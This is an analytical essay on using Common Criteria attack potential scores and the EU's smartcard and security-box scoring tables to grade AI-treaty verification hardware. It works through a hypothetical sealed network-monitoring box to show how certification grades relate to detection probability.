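# Common Criteria attack potential ratings as a grade for untested AI verification hardware

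## What verification hardware must do, and why a grade for it is wanted

Verification hardware is equipment that the parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) install in data centres so that each can check whether the others are keeping the agreement. The agreement might cap the size of training runs or forbid certain uses of a model. Proposals include sealed monitors, recorders on network cables, and AI chips that sign statements about the work they have done. No states have yet signed such an agreement, and most of the equipment exists only as designs, pilots and parts made for other purposes.

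Security engineers already grade other equipment on how well it withstands attack. Under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for certifying IT security, evaluators assign points to an attack for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. The total is the attack's *attack potential*, and a product earns one of five "AVA_VAN" levels according to the attack potential it can resist. FIPS 140, the North American standard for cryptographic modules (devices that hold and use secret keys), sorts physical protection into four levels. Both kinds of level are *resistance grades*, ordered labels for how hard a device is to defeat. Designers of AI agreements would like to use such a grade to estimate how likely a device is to catch a cheat, but it is far from obvious that they can.

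*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) divides an international AI agreement into rules, institutions that enforce them, and technical mechanisms that check compliance. Verification hardware is one of these mechanisms. In one family of designs, a device on a network cable computes hashes of all the data that pass through and sends only the hashes to the inspecting side. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change at all. The inspected side keeps the data. Later the inspectors pick hashes at random, and the inspected side must feed the matching data into a secure facility, where computers compare them with the work it declared. The inspectors learn the result without reading the data. This works only if the device computes its hashes correctly while it sits in a building that belongs to the inspected side. When the inspected side is a government, it is the *host state*, which has physical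 custody of the hardware and may want to defeat it.

### Resistance, evidence and response

Engineers protect a device in such a place in several ways, and the words for them are easy to confuse.

*Tamper resistance* makes entry hard. A bank safe, for example, will not stop a burglar who has unlimited time, but opening it takes hours and tools that few burglars own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines a tamper-resistant measure as one that puts tampering beyond the budgets of some relevant attackers, but not all. It reserves "tamper-proof" for measures that no relevant attacker has the means to beat, a standard that is much harder to meet when one of the attackers is a government.

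*Tamper evidence* means that entry leaves visible traces. For example, the button on a jam jar's lid pops up once someone breaks the vacuum. The button doesn't stop anyone from opening the jar, and it helps only if someone looks at the lid.

*Tamper response* makes the device react when someone breaks into it, much as some banknote cases spray ink over the money when a thief forces them open. Electronic devices usually erase their secret keys, and they must finish before the attacker reaches them. The sensors therefore need power at all times, typically from a battery. A newer approach needs no battery because the device derives its key from tiny physical irregularities in its enclosure, so drilling through the enclosure destroys the key.

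### What the proposals ask for

The most detailed hardware proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which pairs a processor that monitors an AI chip's work with a secure enclosure that protects both from attackers. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, provided that nobody could tamper with a large number of devices unnoticed. Enforcing rules on future use also requires tamper response, meaning that the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker bypasses the controls. Tamper evidence is not enough here because a state that openly withdraws from a treaty no longer cares whether its tampering is detected.

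The project now expects less of the enclosure than it did at first. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) aimed for a mechanism robust to tampering "even from state-level adversaries". In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne judged that nation-state attackers "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures", and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. They knew of four products on sale with the highest FIPS 140 rating and of no public break of any of them. This is weak evidence of security, since the makers publish little about their defences and a government laboratory that broke one would have no reason to announce it. For AI chips, Petrie and Aarne propose a best-effort tamper-evident enclosure within one to three years, at two to ten person-years of work, "ideally" tested by a red team (a group hired to attack it) before anyone relies on it.

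O'Gara and colleagues drew on an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They review four uses of hardware: verifying what a chip computed, how many chips are wired together and where a chip is, and licensing its operation. None of these is worth much if the owner can alter the hardware. They point out that chip security has mostly protected the user from outsiders, whereas here the user may be the attacker. They also find that engineers have not extensively tested existing tamper protections on high-performance AI chips. Much of the research concerns smart cards and small controllers, which draw little power. An AI chip draws hundreds of watts, so its enclosure must release that heat while still keeping probes out.

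*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is the broadest of the three studies and the more optimistic about schedules. Devices outside the AI chip, such as network recorders, might take as little as several months of focused effort to design, build and deploy. The report is no more optimistic than the others about tampering. Harack, Trager and colleagues write that tamper resistance and tamper evidence are simple in theory but very difficult to achieve against a state that will spend time and money on defeating them. Some of the mechanisms they survey lack even a prototype. They therefore surround the hardware with inspections, cameras and other sensors instead of relying on the enclosure alone.

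Others have reached much the same position. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) would put network recorders in tamper-evident enclosures and have inspectors routinely examine a random sample. They expect that states could get round the hardware layers until research makes substantial progress, and they list tamper-proof server enclosures among the unsolved problems. Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, doubts that full assurance against a highly capable adversary will come soon, if ever, and assumes there will be cameras, sensors or guards around the equipment. This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than the number of papers suggests, because the field is small and Kulp, Petrie and Aarne each worked on more than one of the papers. Still,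 nobody in the field claims to have a device that is ready to withstand a hostile government.

Construction has begun on a small scale. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes a pilot with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. A pilot like this can show that the recording works, but not how well the equipment would withstand a *state-level attacker*, one with a government's money, staff, laboratories, intelligence services and patience.

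### The number a treaty designer wants

Article VII of a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), lists "tamper-proof cameras" among the means of checking how a state uses its chips. If the treaty's technical body finds that the available methods cannot give "sufficient assurance", the state must switch the chips off. A number would help whoever has to decide how much assurance is sufficient.

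Cankaya takes a rule for this from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, who studied "covert" adversaries: parties willing to cheat, but only if they can stay hidden. Write *p* for the probability of detection, *C* for the cost of being caught and *G* for the gain from cheating. Cheating does not pay when

*p* × *C* > *G*.

If exposure would harm a state five times as much as the violation would benefit it, any *p* above 20 per cent deters the violation. If the harm is only a quarter greater than the benefit, *p* has to exceed 80 per cent. A designer who knew *p* for each device could work out how many devices, inspections and cameras to pay for, or conclude that the treaty is not worth signing.

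*Detection probability* needs a careful definition, since looser versions of it give very different numbers. It is the chance that the inspecting side notices a violation, given that the host state commits one and tries to hide it:

P(detection | violation, concealment).

The figure is the chance of detecting a violation that the host state is trying to conceal. It differs from the chance that the state will cheat, which depends on politics, and from the chance that an alarm is genuine, which depends on how often the equipment fails by itself. Leaving out the concealment would make almost any device look better than it is, because a monitor that catches every careless violator may miss every careful one. The violation also has to be specific, because detecting a month of forbidden training on ten thousand chips is a different task from detecting a single forbidden query to a model.

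Part of a verification system does come with such a number. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, consider a host that misreports a fraction *f* of its records while the inspectors challenge *k* hashes at random. The chance of hitting at least one false record is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 challenges have a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. Inspectors can calculate this because they choose the sample themselves and know exactly how they chose it. But the calculation assumes that the hashes match the real traffic. If the host state has broken into the recorder and can make it sign any hashes, the invented records will match the invented hashes, and the 3,200 challenges may find nothing. The 96 per cent figure therefore holds only if the tamper protection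 does, and no one has a formula for how likely that is.

No one can estimate the risk of defeat from past cases either, because no host state has yet operated under verification hardware that it had a strong reason to defeat. Even years of service would provide limited evidence, since successful covert tampering looks the same as no tampering. As Cankaya notes, a state can also test its attacks secretly on replicas and use only those that work reliably. Its failed attempts would then be missing from the record.

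### What certification offers instead

By contrast, a designer could already order a resistance grade, because the laboratories and written procedures exist and several governments accept the results for their own purchases. In work on AI verification, Petrie and Aarne suggest a certification process like that of FIPS 140 for the processor in their design, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest routine audits against "FIPS-inspired standards" for AI hardware.

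Three parties take part in a certification. The developer makes the product, writes down what it protects and against whom, and usually pays for the certification. A licensed or accredited independent laboratory studies the design and tries to break the product. A certification body, often a government agency, checks the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) certifies products under Common Criteria. The American standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security jointly run the FIPS 140 programme. A Common Criteria certificate covers only the *target of evaluation* (TOE), the exact version and configuration that the laboratory examined. The process does not normally provide for a customer who intends to attack the product after delivery.

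The designer wanted a probability of detection but gets a grade, which might be used in three ways. It might *replace* the probability, if there were a sound rule for converting grades into numbers. The designer could then read the top AVA_VAN level off the certificate and write down, say, 90 per cent. It might *bound* the probability, so that a device with a given grade could be relied on for at least some minimum chance of detection, even if nobody knew the true figure. Or it might only *inform* an estimate that rests mainly on other evidence. A treaty could rely heavily on a grade in the first case and still usefully in the second, but in the third the designer would need another source for the number.

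### The monitoring box

The *monitoring box* is an invented example that makes these possibilities easier to test. Most of its parts appear in the proposals above. It is a sealed unit about the size of a rack server, installed in the host state's data centre where the network cables leave the building.

| Part | What it does |
|---|---|
| Optical splitter | Diverts a copy of the light in each fibre into the recorder |
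| Recorder | Computes a hash of each packet of data and adds the time |
| Signing key | A secret number in a security chip; the box signs every batch of hashes with it, so that the inspecting side knows which box sent them |
| Mesh and sensors | Fine wires around the electronics, with temperature and voltage sensors on battery power; a broken wire or an odd reading makes the box erase its key |
| Case and seals | A steel shell with uniquely patterned seals, which inspectors photograph at installation and compare at each visit |

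The case provides tamper resistance, the seals provide tamper evidence, and the mesh provides tamper response. Inspectors visit twice a year. Between visits, the host state's staff control the room, the power supply and the door, and the inspecting side sees only a stream of signed hashes. If the stream stops, inspectors cannot tell from abroad whether the cause was a dead battery or a clumsy attack.

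The signing key is the most valuable thing the host state could steal. With a copy of it, engineers could build a duplicate box that signs invented hashes without interrupting the stream. Cankaya and colleagues designed their gateway to avoid this kind of exposure. It contains no single processor that both sides must trust, and passive splitters let each side check what the other's components send. The monitoring box is cruder and depends almost entirely on protecting one secret, so it is well suited to a resistance grade. It is also easier to protect than an AI chip because it gives off far less heat. Even a perfect enclosure would not help if the host state ran a second cable around it, and only control of the building can rule that out.

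The host state will not accept a sealed foreign machine on its network without proof that the machine is not a spying device, which is an unusual condition for a certified product. To provide that proof, Baker and colleagues would give both sides the same simple, openly published design and let the inspected side scan the boxes and take a random sample of them apart. The host state's engineers would therefore have the drawings, and would have dismantled several boxes, before the first one went into service. Common Criteria can add points to an attack's score when the design is secret and when samples are hard to obtain.

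## How Common Criteria scores an attack

Those points come from a table in Annex B of the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook that Common Criteria laboratories follow. The handbook comes from the Common Criteria Maintenance Board (CCMB), which maintains the criteria for the governments that recognise one another's certificates. The annex covers how to search for weaknesses, score attacks that exploit them, and decide whether the product passes.

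The approach is older than Common Criteria. In 1991 France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom jointly issued the Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria (ITSEC). ITSEC rated a security mechanism as basic, medium or high according to the expertise, opportunity and resources an attacker would need to defeat it. A 1993 companion manual added tables that converted time, expertise, equipment and insider help into numbers. Later in the decade, European and North American governments merged their criteria into Common Criteria and kept the method.

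The points have not changed since 2022. In CCMB's latest list of corrections, *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025), the entries on Annex B only repair cross-references. The handbook is also published as an international standard. The latest edition of that standard, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), changed Annex B from "informative" to "normative", which means it is now a requirement rather than guidance.

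### The five factors

An evaluator takes one attack on one product and assesses five things somebody would need to carry it out.

*Elapsed time* runs from the first search for a weakness to the end of a successful attack, so it includes months of desk study as well as hours of work on the product.

*Expertise* means general skill with the type of product and with attack methods. A layman has none. A proficient person knows how the security of such products behaves, and an expert also understands the underlying hardware, protocols and cryptography and can devise new attacks. The top level, "multiple experts", applies only when separate steps need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography. Otherwise, the size of the team does not affect the level.

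*Knowledge of the TOE* means information about the specific product under evaluation. The information is public if anyone can find it, restricted if the developer shares it with other organisations under non-disclosure agreements, sensitive if only certain teams at the developer have it, and critical if only a few individuals have it. The points for this factor depend on how well the developer keeps secrets, so an attack that needs only published drawings gets none.

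*Window of opportunity* is the access an attack requires. Evaluators consider the length of access and the number of samples, because an attacker may destroy several devices before succeeding with one. Access is "easy" if the attack needs less than a day and fewer than ten samples, and "moderate" if it needs less than a month and fewer than a hundred samples. It is "difficult" if the attack needs at least a month or at least a hundred samples. Access is "unlimited" if the attacker can easily get enough samples and runs no risk of discovery while using them.

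The remaining level, "none", rules an attack out because nobody could get enough access to complete it. CCMB gives the examples of a key that changes every week when the attack takes two weeks, and a building where regular patrols would discover the intruder before the attack was finished. Window of opportunity is the only one of the five factors that includes the risk of discovery, and even here the evaluator picks a category rather than estimating a probability.

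*Equipment* is standard if the attacker can readily obtain it, like a protocol analyser or a downloaded script. Specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire, and CCMB's examples are power-analysis tools and hundreds of linked PCs. Bespoke equipment must be specially made, has controlled distribution or is very expensive. If separate steps of an attack need clearly different test benches of specialised equipment, the evaluator rates them together as bespoke. "Multiple bespoke" applies when separate steps need different types of bespoke equipment.

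CCMB assigns these points:

| Factor | Level | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to one day | 0 |
| | Up to one week | 1 |
| | Up to two weeks | 2 |
| | Up to one month | 4 |
| | Up to two months | 7 |
| | Up to three months | 10 |
| | Up to four months | 13 |
| | Up to five months | 15 |
| | Up to six months | 17 |
| | More than six months | 19 |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 |
| | Proficient | 3 |
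| | Expert | 6 |
| | Multiple experts | 8 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 |
| | Restricted | 3 |
| | Sensitive | 7 |
| | Critical | 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unnecessary or unlimited | 0 |
| | Easy | 1 |
| | Moderate | 4 |
| | Difficult | 10 |
| | None | Attack not possible |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| | Specialised | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 7 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 9 |

The evaluator adds the five figures to get a total from 0 to 57. Evaluators may choose values between the levels. For instance, if an attack needs twenty samples, they may give the window of opportunity a value between 1 and 4, since twenty is close to the limit for "easy".

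Attackers can often trade one factor for another. An expert may need a week where a proficient engineer needs three months, and a better instrument may shorten the work further. When such a choice exists, CCMB tells evaluators to use the less expensive combination for the exploitation phase.

The points for elapsed time stop increasing after six months. A seven-month attack and a seven-year attack both get 19 points for time, although the longer one is feasible for many governments but few criminals.

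### From points to a level

The total falls into one of five bands. In the table below, the second column describes the attack and the third describes the product that the attack defeats.

| Points of the cheapest successful attack | Potential the attack requires | Strongest attacker the product resists | Levels met | Levels failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | None of the rated levels | None | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 |
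| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | Basic | AVA_VAN.1 and 2 | AVA_VAN.3 to 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.1 to 3 | AVA_VAN.4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | Moderate | AVA_VAN.1 to 4 | AVA_VAN.5 |
| 25 and above | Beyond High | High | AVA_VAN.1 to 5 | None |

The two columns use the same words one step apart, which is easy to misread. If an attack requires High potential, an attacker with High potential can carry it out, so the product resists only Moderate attackers. In CCMB's example, a developer claimed AVA_VAN.5 for a product, but the product failed because the evaluators broke it with an attack worth 21 points, which is in the High band. A product resists High attackers only if every successful attack on it requires more than High potential, which means at least 25 points.

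The top band covers totals from 25 to 57, which is more than half of the possible totals. Common Criteria has no level above AVA_VAN.5, so a device whose easiest attack scores 26 gets the same grade as one whose easiest attack scores 50. Few attackers of ordinary products could carry out either attack, so the shared grade hardly matters for those products. It matters a good deal for verification hardware, because the attackers of interest may all have attack potential in the top band.

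Many certificates display a different label, the evaluation assurance level (EAL). An EAL is a package of requirements for design documents, testing, delivery and other matters, and it includes an AVA_VAN level. EAL1 includes AVA_VAN.1, EAL2 and EAL3 include AVA_VAN.2, EAL4 includes AVA_VAN.3, EAL5 includes AVA_VAN.4, and EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5. Because developers can add a higher AVA_VAN level to a lower package, readers need the AVA_VAN level itself to know how much attack a product withstood.

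### The cheapest attack decides

The developer chooses the level in advance and states it in the *security target*, the document that sets out what the product protects and against whom. CCMB suggests choosing the level by listing the attacks that the product must withstand, scoring each one and taking the highest score. If that score is in the Moderate band, the developer can claim AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5.

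The laboratory then tries to disprove the claim. Its evaluators list the possible attack scenarios for the product in its intended environment. They analyse each scenario on paper, score it and, where necessary, test it on the product. They then compare the score of each successful attack with the claimed level, and the product fails if any of these scores is too low for that level.

The rule can be written in one line. If the successful attacks have scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, the product meets a level when

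min(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *t*,

where the threshold *t* is 10 for AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2, 14 for AVA_VAN.3, 20 for AVA_VAN.4 and 25 for AVA_VAN.5. Only the lowest score counts. A product that withstands nine ingenious attacks and falls to a tenth, simple one gets the grade of the simple one. This is sensible, since a real attacker would also choose the easiest way in.

But the minimum covers only the attacks that the evaluators found. If they missed a lower-scoring attack, the true minimum is lower than the one on file. It cannot be higher if they scored their own attacks correctly, so missed attacks can only make a product look stronger than it is. If no attack succeeds, the product passes without a score, and its certificate is not based on any measurement of how hard the product is to break.

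Evaluators need not carry out every attack in full. If an experiment reveals part of a secret key, they must consider how an attacker would obtain the rest, perhaps by further measurement or by trying all the remaining possibilities. They may stop once the whole attack is clearly realistic. Exploitation means repeating the attack on another unit from written instructions, and evaluators often estimate the effort this would take and record their reasons. CCMB accepts that in some cases only a complete attack will show that an attack is realistic.

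Evaluators also spend little effort on attacks well above the claimed level. CSEC, the Swedish certification body, observes in *Scheme Note 22* (2022) that the procedure tends to disregard attacks two or more categories above the assumed attacker's level. Evaluators have to report remaining weaknesses only in the next category up. A certificate at AVA_VAN.2, for example, gives no information about whether the product would survive a Moderate attack.

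### How hard the evaluators look

Missed attacks inflate the grade, so its reliability depends on how thoroughly evaluators search for them. The search becomes more thorough and the assumed attacker becomes stronger from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5.

At AVA_VAN.1 the evaluators search public information for known weaknesses and test whether any can be exploited in the product. At AVA_VAN.2 the assumed attacker still has Basic attack potential, but the evaluators also study the developer's documents with a list of general weaknesses in mind. For both levels CCMB expects them to know the security bulletins and mailing lists for this type of product, but not particular conference papers or university theses.

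At AVA_VAN.3, the public search expands to include academic research. The study of the documents also becomes "focused", meaning that evaluators follow up anything that worries them. For instance, an interface might be so complicated that it probably contains a mistake, even though nobody has identified one yet. At AVA_VAN.4, the study becomes "methodical". Evaluators decide beforehand which documents to examine and what kinds of flaw to look for, then work through all the design evidence.

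AVA_VAN.5 differs from AVA_VAN.4 mainly in assuming a stronger attacker and using special guidance for certain technologies, such as the separate scoring tables for chips and sealed boxes. The vulnerability analysis is methodical at both levels, and CCMB notes in its errata that the work steps for AVA_VAN.5 are copies of those for AVA_VAN.4.

The list of general weaknesses has five headings: bypassing, tampering, direct attack, monitoring and misuse. Several apply closely to the monitoring box. Tampering includes probing the electronics, disturbing them with heat or sudden voltage changes, and replacing the whole device. Monitoring, in this sense, includes working out secrets from the power a chip draws or the time its operations take. In a direct attack, such as guessing a password, success depends on the number of attempts.

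A host state could carry out a replacement attack by using a stolen signing key and swapping the monitoring box for a duplicate. CCMB calls for secure delivery procedures to prevent a swap on the way to the customer. Once a device is in service, CCMB relies on user guidance and the device's surroundings to assure users that it is genuine, but the host state controls the monitoring box's surroundings.

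Evaluators can also exclude an attack because of the product's surroundings. The errata restore a step that CCMB left out when it copied the AVA_VAN.5 instructions. In that step's example, evaluators may treat a weakness to tampering as unexploitable if only authorised users can reach the product. That is reasonable for a machine in a bank's own locked room, but in the host state's data centre the authorised users are the people most likely to tamper. The security target for a monitoring box would have to identify them plainly as potential attackers, or the laboratory could properly exclude the attacks that matter most.

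Much of the search relies on what other people have already discovered, which is a further difficulty for a new device. Evaluators of a popular operating system can try years of published attacks. For a monitoring box that nobody outside the project has touched, a public search would find almost nothing about the box itself, so a pass at AVA_VAN.1 would mean very little. The search might still find flaws in parts the developer bought from others, such as the security chip. From AVA_VAN.2 upwards, the 2022 criteria require developers to list such parts, and the errata add the missing instructions for evaluators to check them.

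Even a good search soon goes out of date, so CSEC recommends searching the public databases again if 30 days or more pass between the last search and the final evaluation report.

### Guessing a pass number

CCMB works through one example in full. Users log in to a computer system with a pass number of four to six digits. No digit may appear twice, and runs such as 3456 or 6543 are not allowed. Anyone can use the terminals for as long as they like.

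The evaluators assume the worst, which is that the user has chosen only four digits. The first digit can then be any of ten, the second any of the remaining nine, and so on, for a total of

10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040.

Excluding the seven rising runs and seven falling runs leaves 5,026 of these numbers. A terminal locks for an hour after the sixth wrong guess, but the count returns to zero after five minutes. A careful attacker therefore makes five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour. On average the attacker needs to try half of the numbers, and these 2,513 guesses take about 42 hours.

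A layman with standard equipment and no inside knowledge can carry out this attack within a week, and CCMB gives it 1 point, for the time taken. CCMB describes the access as "easy", which would add a second point if it meant the level of that name. The "unlimited" level, at 0 points, fits better, because 42 hours is too long for "easy" and nobody controls the terminals. CCMB also calls the result too low to count as Basic, although its own table puts every score from 0 to 9 in the Basic band. Neither slip affects the outcome, because any score below 10 fails the product at every level, but they show how much interpretation and judgement even a simple score requires.

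Unusually, the chance of success in this example is easy to calculate. After ten hours the attacker has tried 600 of the 5,026 numbers and has a 12 per cent chance of having found the right one. After 24 hours the chance is 29 per cent. Nobody could calculate either probability from the score of 1 point.

The developer could require six digits instead of four. That would leave about 151,000 possible numbers, thirty times as many, and the average attack would take over seven weeks. The time would then score 7 points instead of 1. With access still unlimited, the total would be 7, and the product would still fail at every level.

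### An attack on the monitoring box

The first score for the monitoring box is for an attack by an outsider, such as a criminal group, that wants a copy of the signing key. Common Criteria evaluations usually cover this kind of attacker.

One hardware expert obtains the layout of the wire mesh, which only the developer's enclosure team is supposed to have. The expert spends four weeks studying it and preparing a bench of power-analysis tools. In another three weeks, using a few boxes, the expert gets past the mesh without triggering the sensors and works out the key from the security chip's power draw. The attack takes seven weeks.

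| Factor | What the attack needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Seven weeks, so up to two months | 7 |
| Expertise | One hardware expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | The mesh layout, which is sensitive | 7 |
| Window of opportunity | Three weeks with a few boxes, so moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | One bench of specialised tools | 4 |
| **Total** | | **28** |

A score of 28 is rated Beyond High. If this is the lowest-scoring attack the laboratory finds, the box meets AVA_VAN.5, the highest grade available, even though the attack works. The certificate would mean that breaking the box takes more than High attack potential, but one expert with some purchasable tools could do it in seven weeks.

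A change in a single factor could also be enough to lower the grade. If the developer had shared the mesh layout with a supplier under a non-disclosure agreement, the layout would count as restricted, worth 3 points instead of 7. The total would drop to 24, and the box would fail AVA_VAN.5 even though the hardware was the same. Unlimited access instead of moderate access would have the same effect. A host state differs from this attacker in several factors at once.

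A second, easier attack could make the first irrelevant to the grade. Suppose an evaluator finds that the developer left a testing port active on the recorder and that the key can be read through it. CCMB lists forgotten developer's tools among the "dangerous features" to look for. A proficient engineer (3) with restricted documents (3) and an ordinary laptop (0) needs less than a week in all (1) and a few hours with one box (1). That makes 8 points, so the box now fails at every level, even though the mesh is as good as before.

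### Limits that CCMB acknowledges

CCMB calls its points table a guide and writes that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for particular technologies and environments. It describes the method as a way to remove "some of the subjectivity" from evaluation. CCMB also acknowledges that evaluators find some weaknesses through experience, in a way that others could not reproduce, so the search for attacks remains partly subjective too. Two competent laboratories might therefore find different lowest-scoring attacks on the same device.

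An attacker may also find a product much easier to break by combining several weaknesses that each score well when an evaluator rates them separately. Evaluators could treat every combination as a separate attack scenario, but ten weaknesses already have 1,023 possible combinations, so in practice they have to choose the ones that seem promising.

The basic model also leaves out luck, although evaluators may cite it to justify a different rating. A method that gets through the mesh one time in ten and destroys the box the other nine times would need ten boxes on average. That moves the window of opportunity from "easy" to "moderate", so the method scores only 3 points more than one that never fails. Yet inspectors would be much more likely to detect it, because nine destroyed boxes would be hard to overlook.

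CCMB defines attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but the table has no points for motivation. One reason is that, except at the extremes, it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation. A treaty designer has little use for that probability anyway, because detection probability already assumes a violation. CCMB also says that a highly motivated attacker will probably acquire enough expertise and resources to defeat the protection. This is more troubling for verification hardware, because a state that has decided to break an important treaty in secret would surely be highly motivated.

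Finally, the vulnerability analysis does not cover weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. Evaluators check elsewhere that the developer has implemented an algorithm correctly, but not whether the algorithm itself is sound. The monitoring box depends on a hash algorithm and a signature algorithm. If the host state's mathematicians found a way to forge the signatures, they could invent records without opening the case, and the box would keep its AVA_VAN.5 certificate.

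## The scoring tables for chips and for sealed boxes

A European laboratory would score the monitoring box with an adjusted version of CCMB's general table. CCMB allows adjustments for particular technologies, and European certifiers have made them for two kinds of hardware. The first is smartcards and similar chips, such as those in passports, SIM cards and payment cards. The second is "hardware devices with security boxes", in which an enclosure protects several electronic components. The monitoring box is of the second kind, but the security chip that holds its signing key would come under the smartcard rules.

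### The documents in force

Both tables are now part of the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The scheme grew out of SOG-IS, an evaluation framework that 17 member states already used, according to *EUCC Certification Scheme*, a web page from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Working groups under SOG-IS drew up the tables from evaluation experience and industry advice, and ENISA reissued them.

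The current texts are ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) and *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), both in version 2. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), they apply to certifications at AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5 that begin on or after 29 December 2025. Evaluations already under way may continue with the earlier versions. CENELEC's draft standard *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026) also relies on the smartcard rules to test chips against the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

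*Annex II Critical Products with Digital Elements* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) describes devices with security boxes as products, made of several discrete components, that handle sensitive data securely or perform cryptographic operations. The European Commission recommends standard sets of security requirements for three types of these devices: payment terminals, hardware security modules (sealed computers that guard secret keys for banks and other organisations) and tachographs, which record how long lorry drivers have been driving. The tachograph is the most similar of the three to the monitoring box, because it travels with people who may have a reason to falsify its records.

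### Working out an attack and repeating it

Common Criteria's general method scored an attack in two phases until version 3.1, according to the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023). The Joint Interpretation Library, the SOG-IS document series from which ENISA took its tables, kept the two phases because customers needed them to manage their risks.

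*Identification* means devising an attack and showing that it works on the product. It includes building any special equipment and ends with a script of step-by-step instructions. For *exploitation*, evaluators assume that a different attacker repeats the attack on another unit, with all the information gathered in identification. ENISA calls this assumption a worst case because rival criminal organisations may not share what they know.

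A bank with ten thousand payment terminals has good reason to distinguish the effort of devising an attack from the effort of repeating it. If a gang needs months to devise an attack but anybody can then repeat it in an afternoon, publishing it online endangers every terminal. If each repetition takes an expert three weeks, the bank will probably lose a few terminals and have time to replace the rest.

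Evaluators score both phases and add the results, because the two phases together make up the complete attack. The sum hides what the bank wanted to know, since an attack with 24 points for identification and 10 for exploitation gives a product the same grade as one with 10 and 24. The first threatens far more units because it takes only 10 points to repeat. Evaluators record both figures in their technical report, so a treaty body could ask to see them.

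Within each phase, evaluators score the attack as a whole, because adding up scores for each step would count the same expert or microscope several times. A full attack must also reach something of value, such as the signing key, so getting through the monitoring box's mesh is not enough on its own.

In some products, a single secret *master key* protects every unit. If an attacker extracts it during identification, ENISA allows no points for exploitation, because the script already contains the key and the next attacker has nothing left to do. ENISA states this rule for smartcards, but the same reasoning applies to sealed boxes.

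Scores can also fall as an attack technique ages. When evaluators invent a new attack, the time and expertise spent developing it count towards the score at first. The certification body then sets a date after which this development work no longer counts. An unchanged device may therefore score lower a few years after its certification.

### Smartcards and similar chips

The smartcard table has five factors that apply in both phases and a sixth, for special test samples, that applies only in identification. It uses the number of samples instead of the window of opportunity, because ENISA assumes attackers can obtain cards and study them for as long as they like.

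| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | More than four months (exceptional) | 6 | 10 |
| | More than one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Less than one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Less than one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Less than one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Less than one hour | 0 | 0 |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Layman | 0 | 0 |
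| Knowledge of the TOE | Critical+ | 9 | Not practical |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 |
| | Public | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the TOE | More than 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
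| | None | 0 | 0 |
| Open samples or known secrets | Critical | 9 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Public or not required | 0 | – |

A chip gets no rating if its lowest-scoring successful attack has 15 points or fewer. It resists Basic attackers at 16 to 20 points, Enhanced-Basic at 21 to 24, Moderate at 25 to 30 and High at 31 or more.

"Critical+" is for design information that only a few people know and that an insider could hardly remove from the developer's premises unnoticed. Information that an attacker needed in identification adds no further points in exploitation, because the script already includes it.

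For equipment, ENISA uses the purchase price as its main guide:

| Price of the instrument or workstation | Category | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Up to €10,000 | Standard | Low-end oscilloscope, high-end graphics card |
| €10,000 to €200,000 | Specialised | Micro-probing workstation, 3D X-ray workstation |
| Over €200,000 | Bespoke | High-end electron microscope, high-end focused ion beam (a tool that cuts and rewires chips) |

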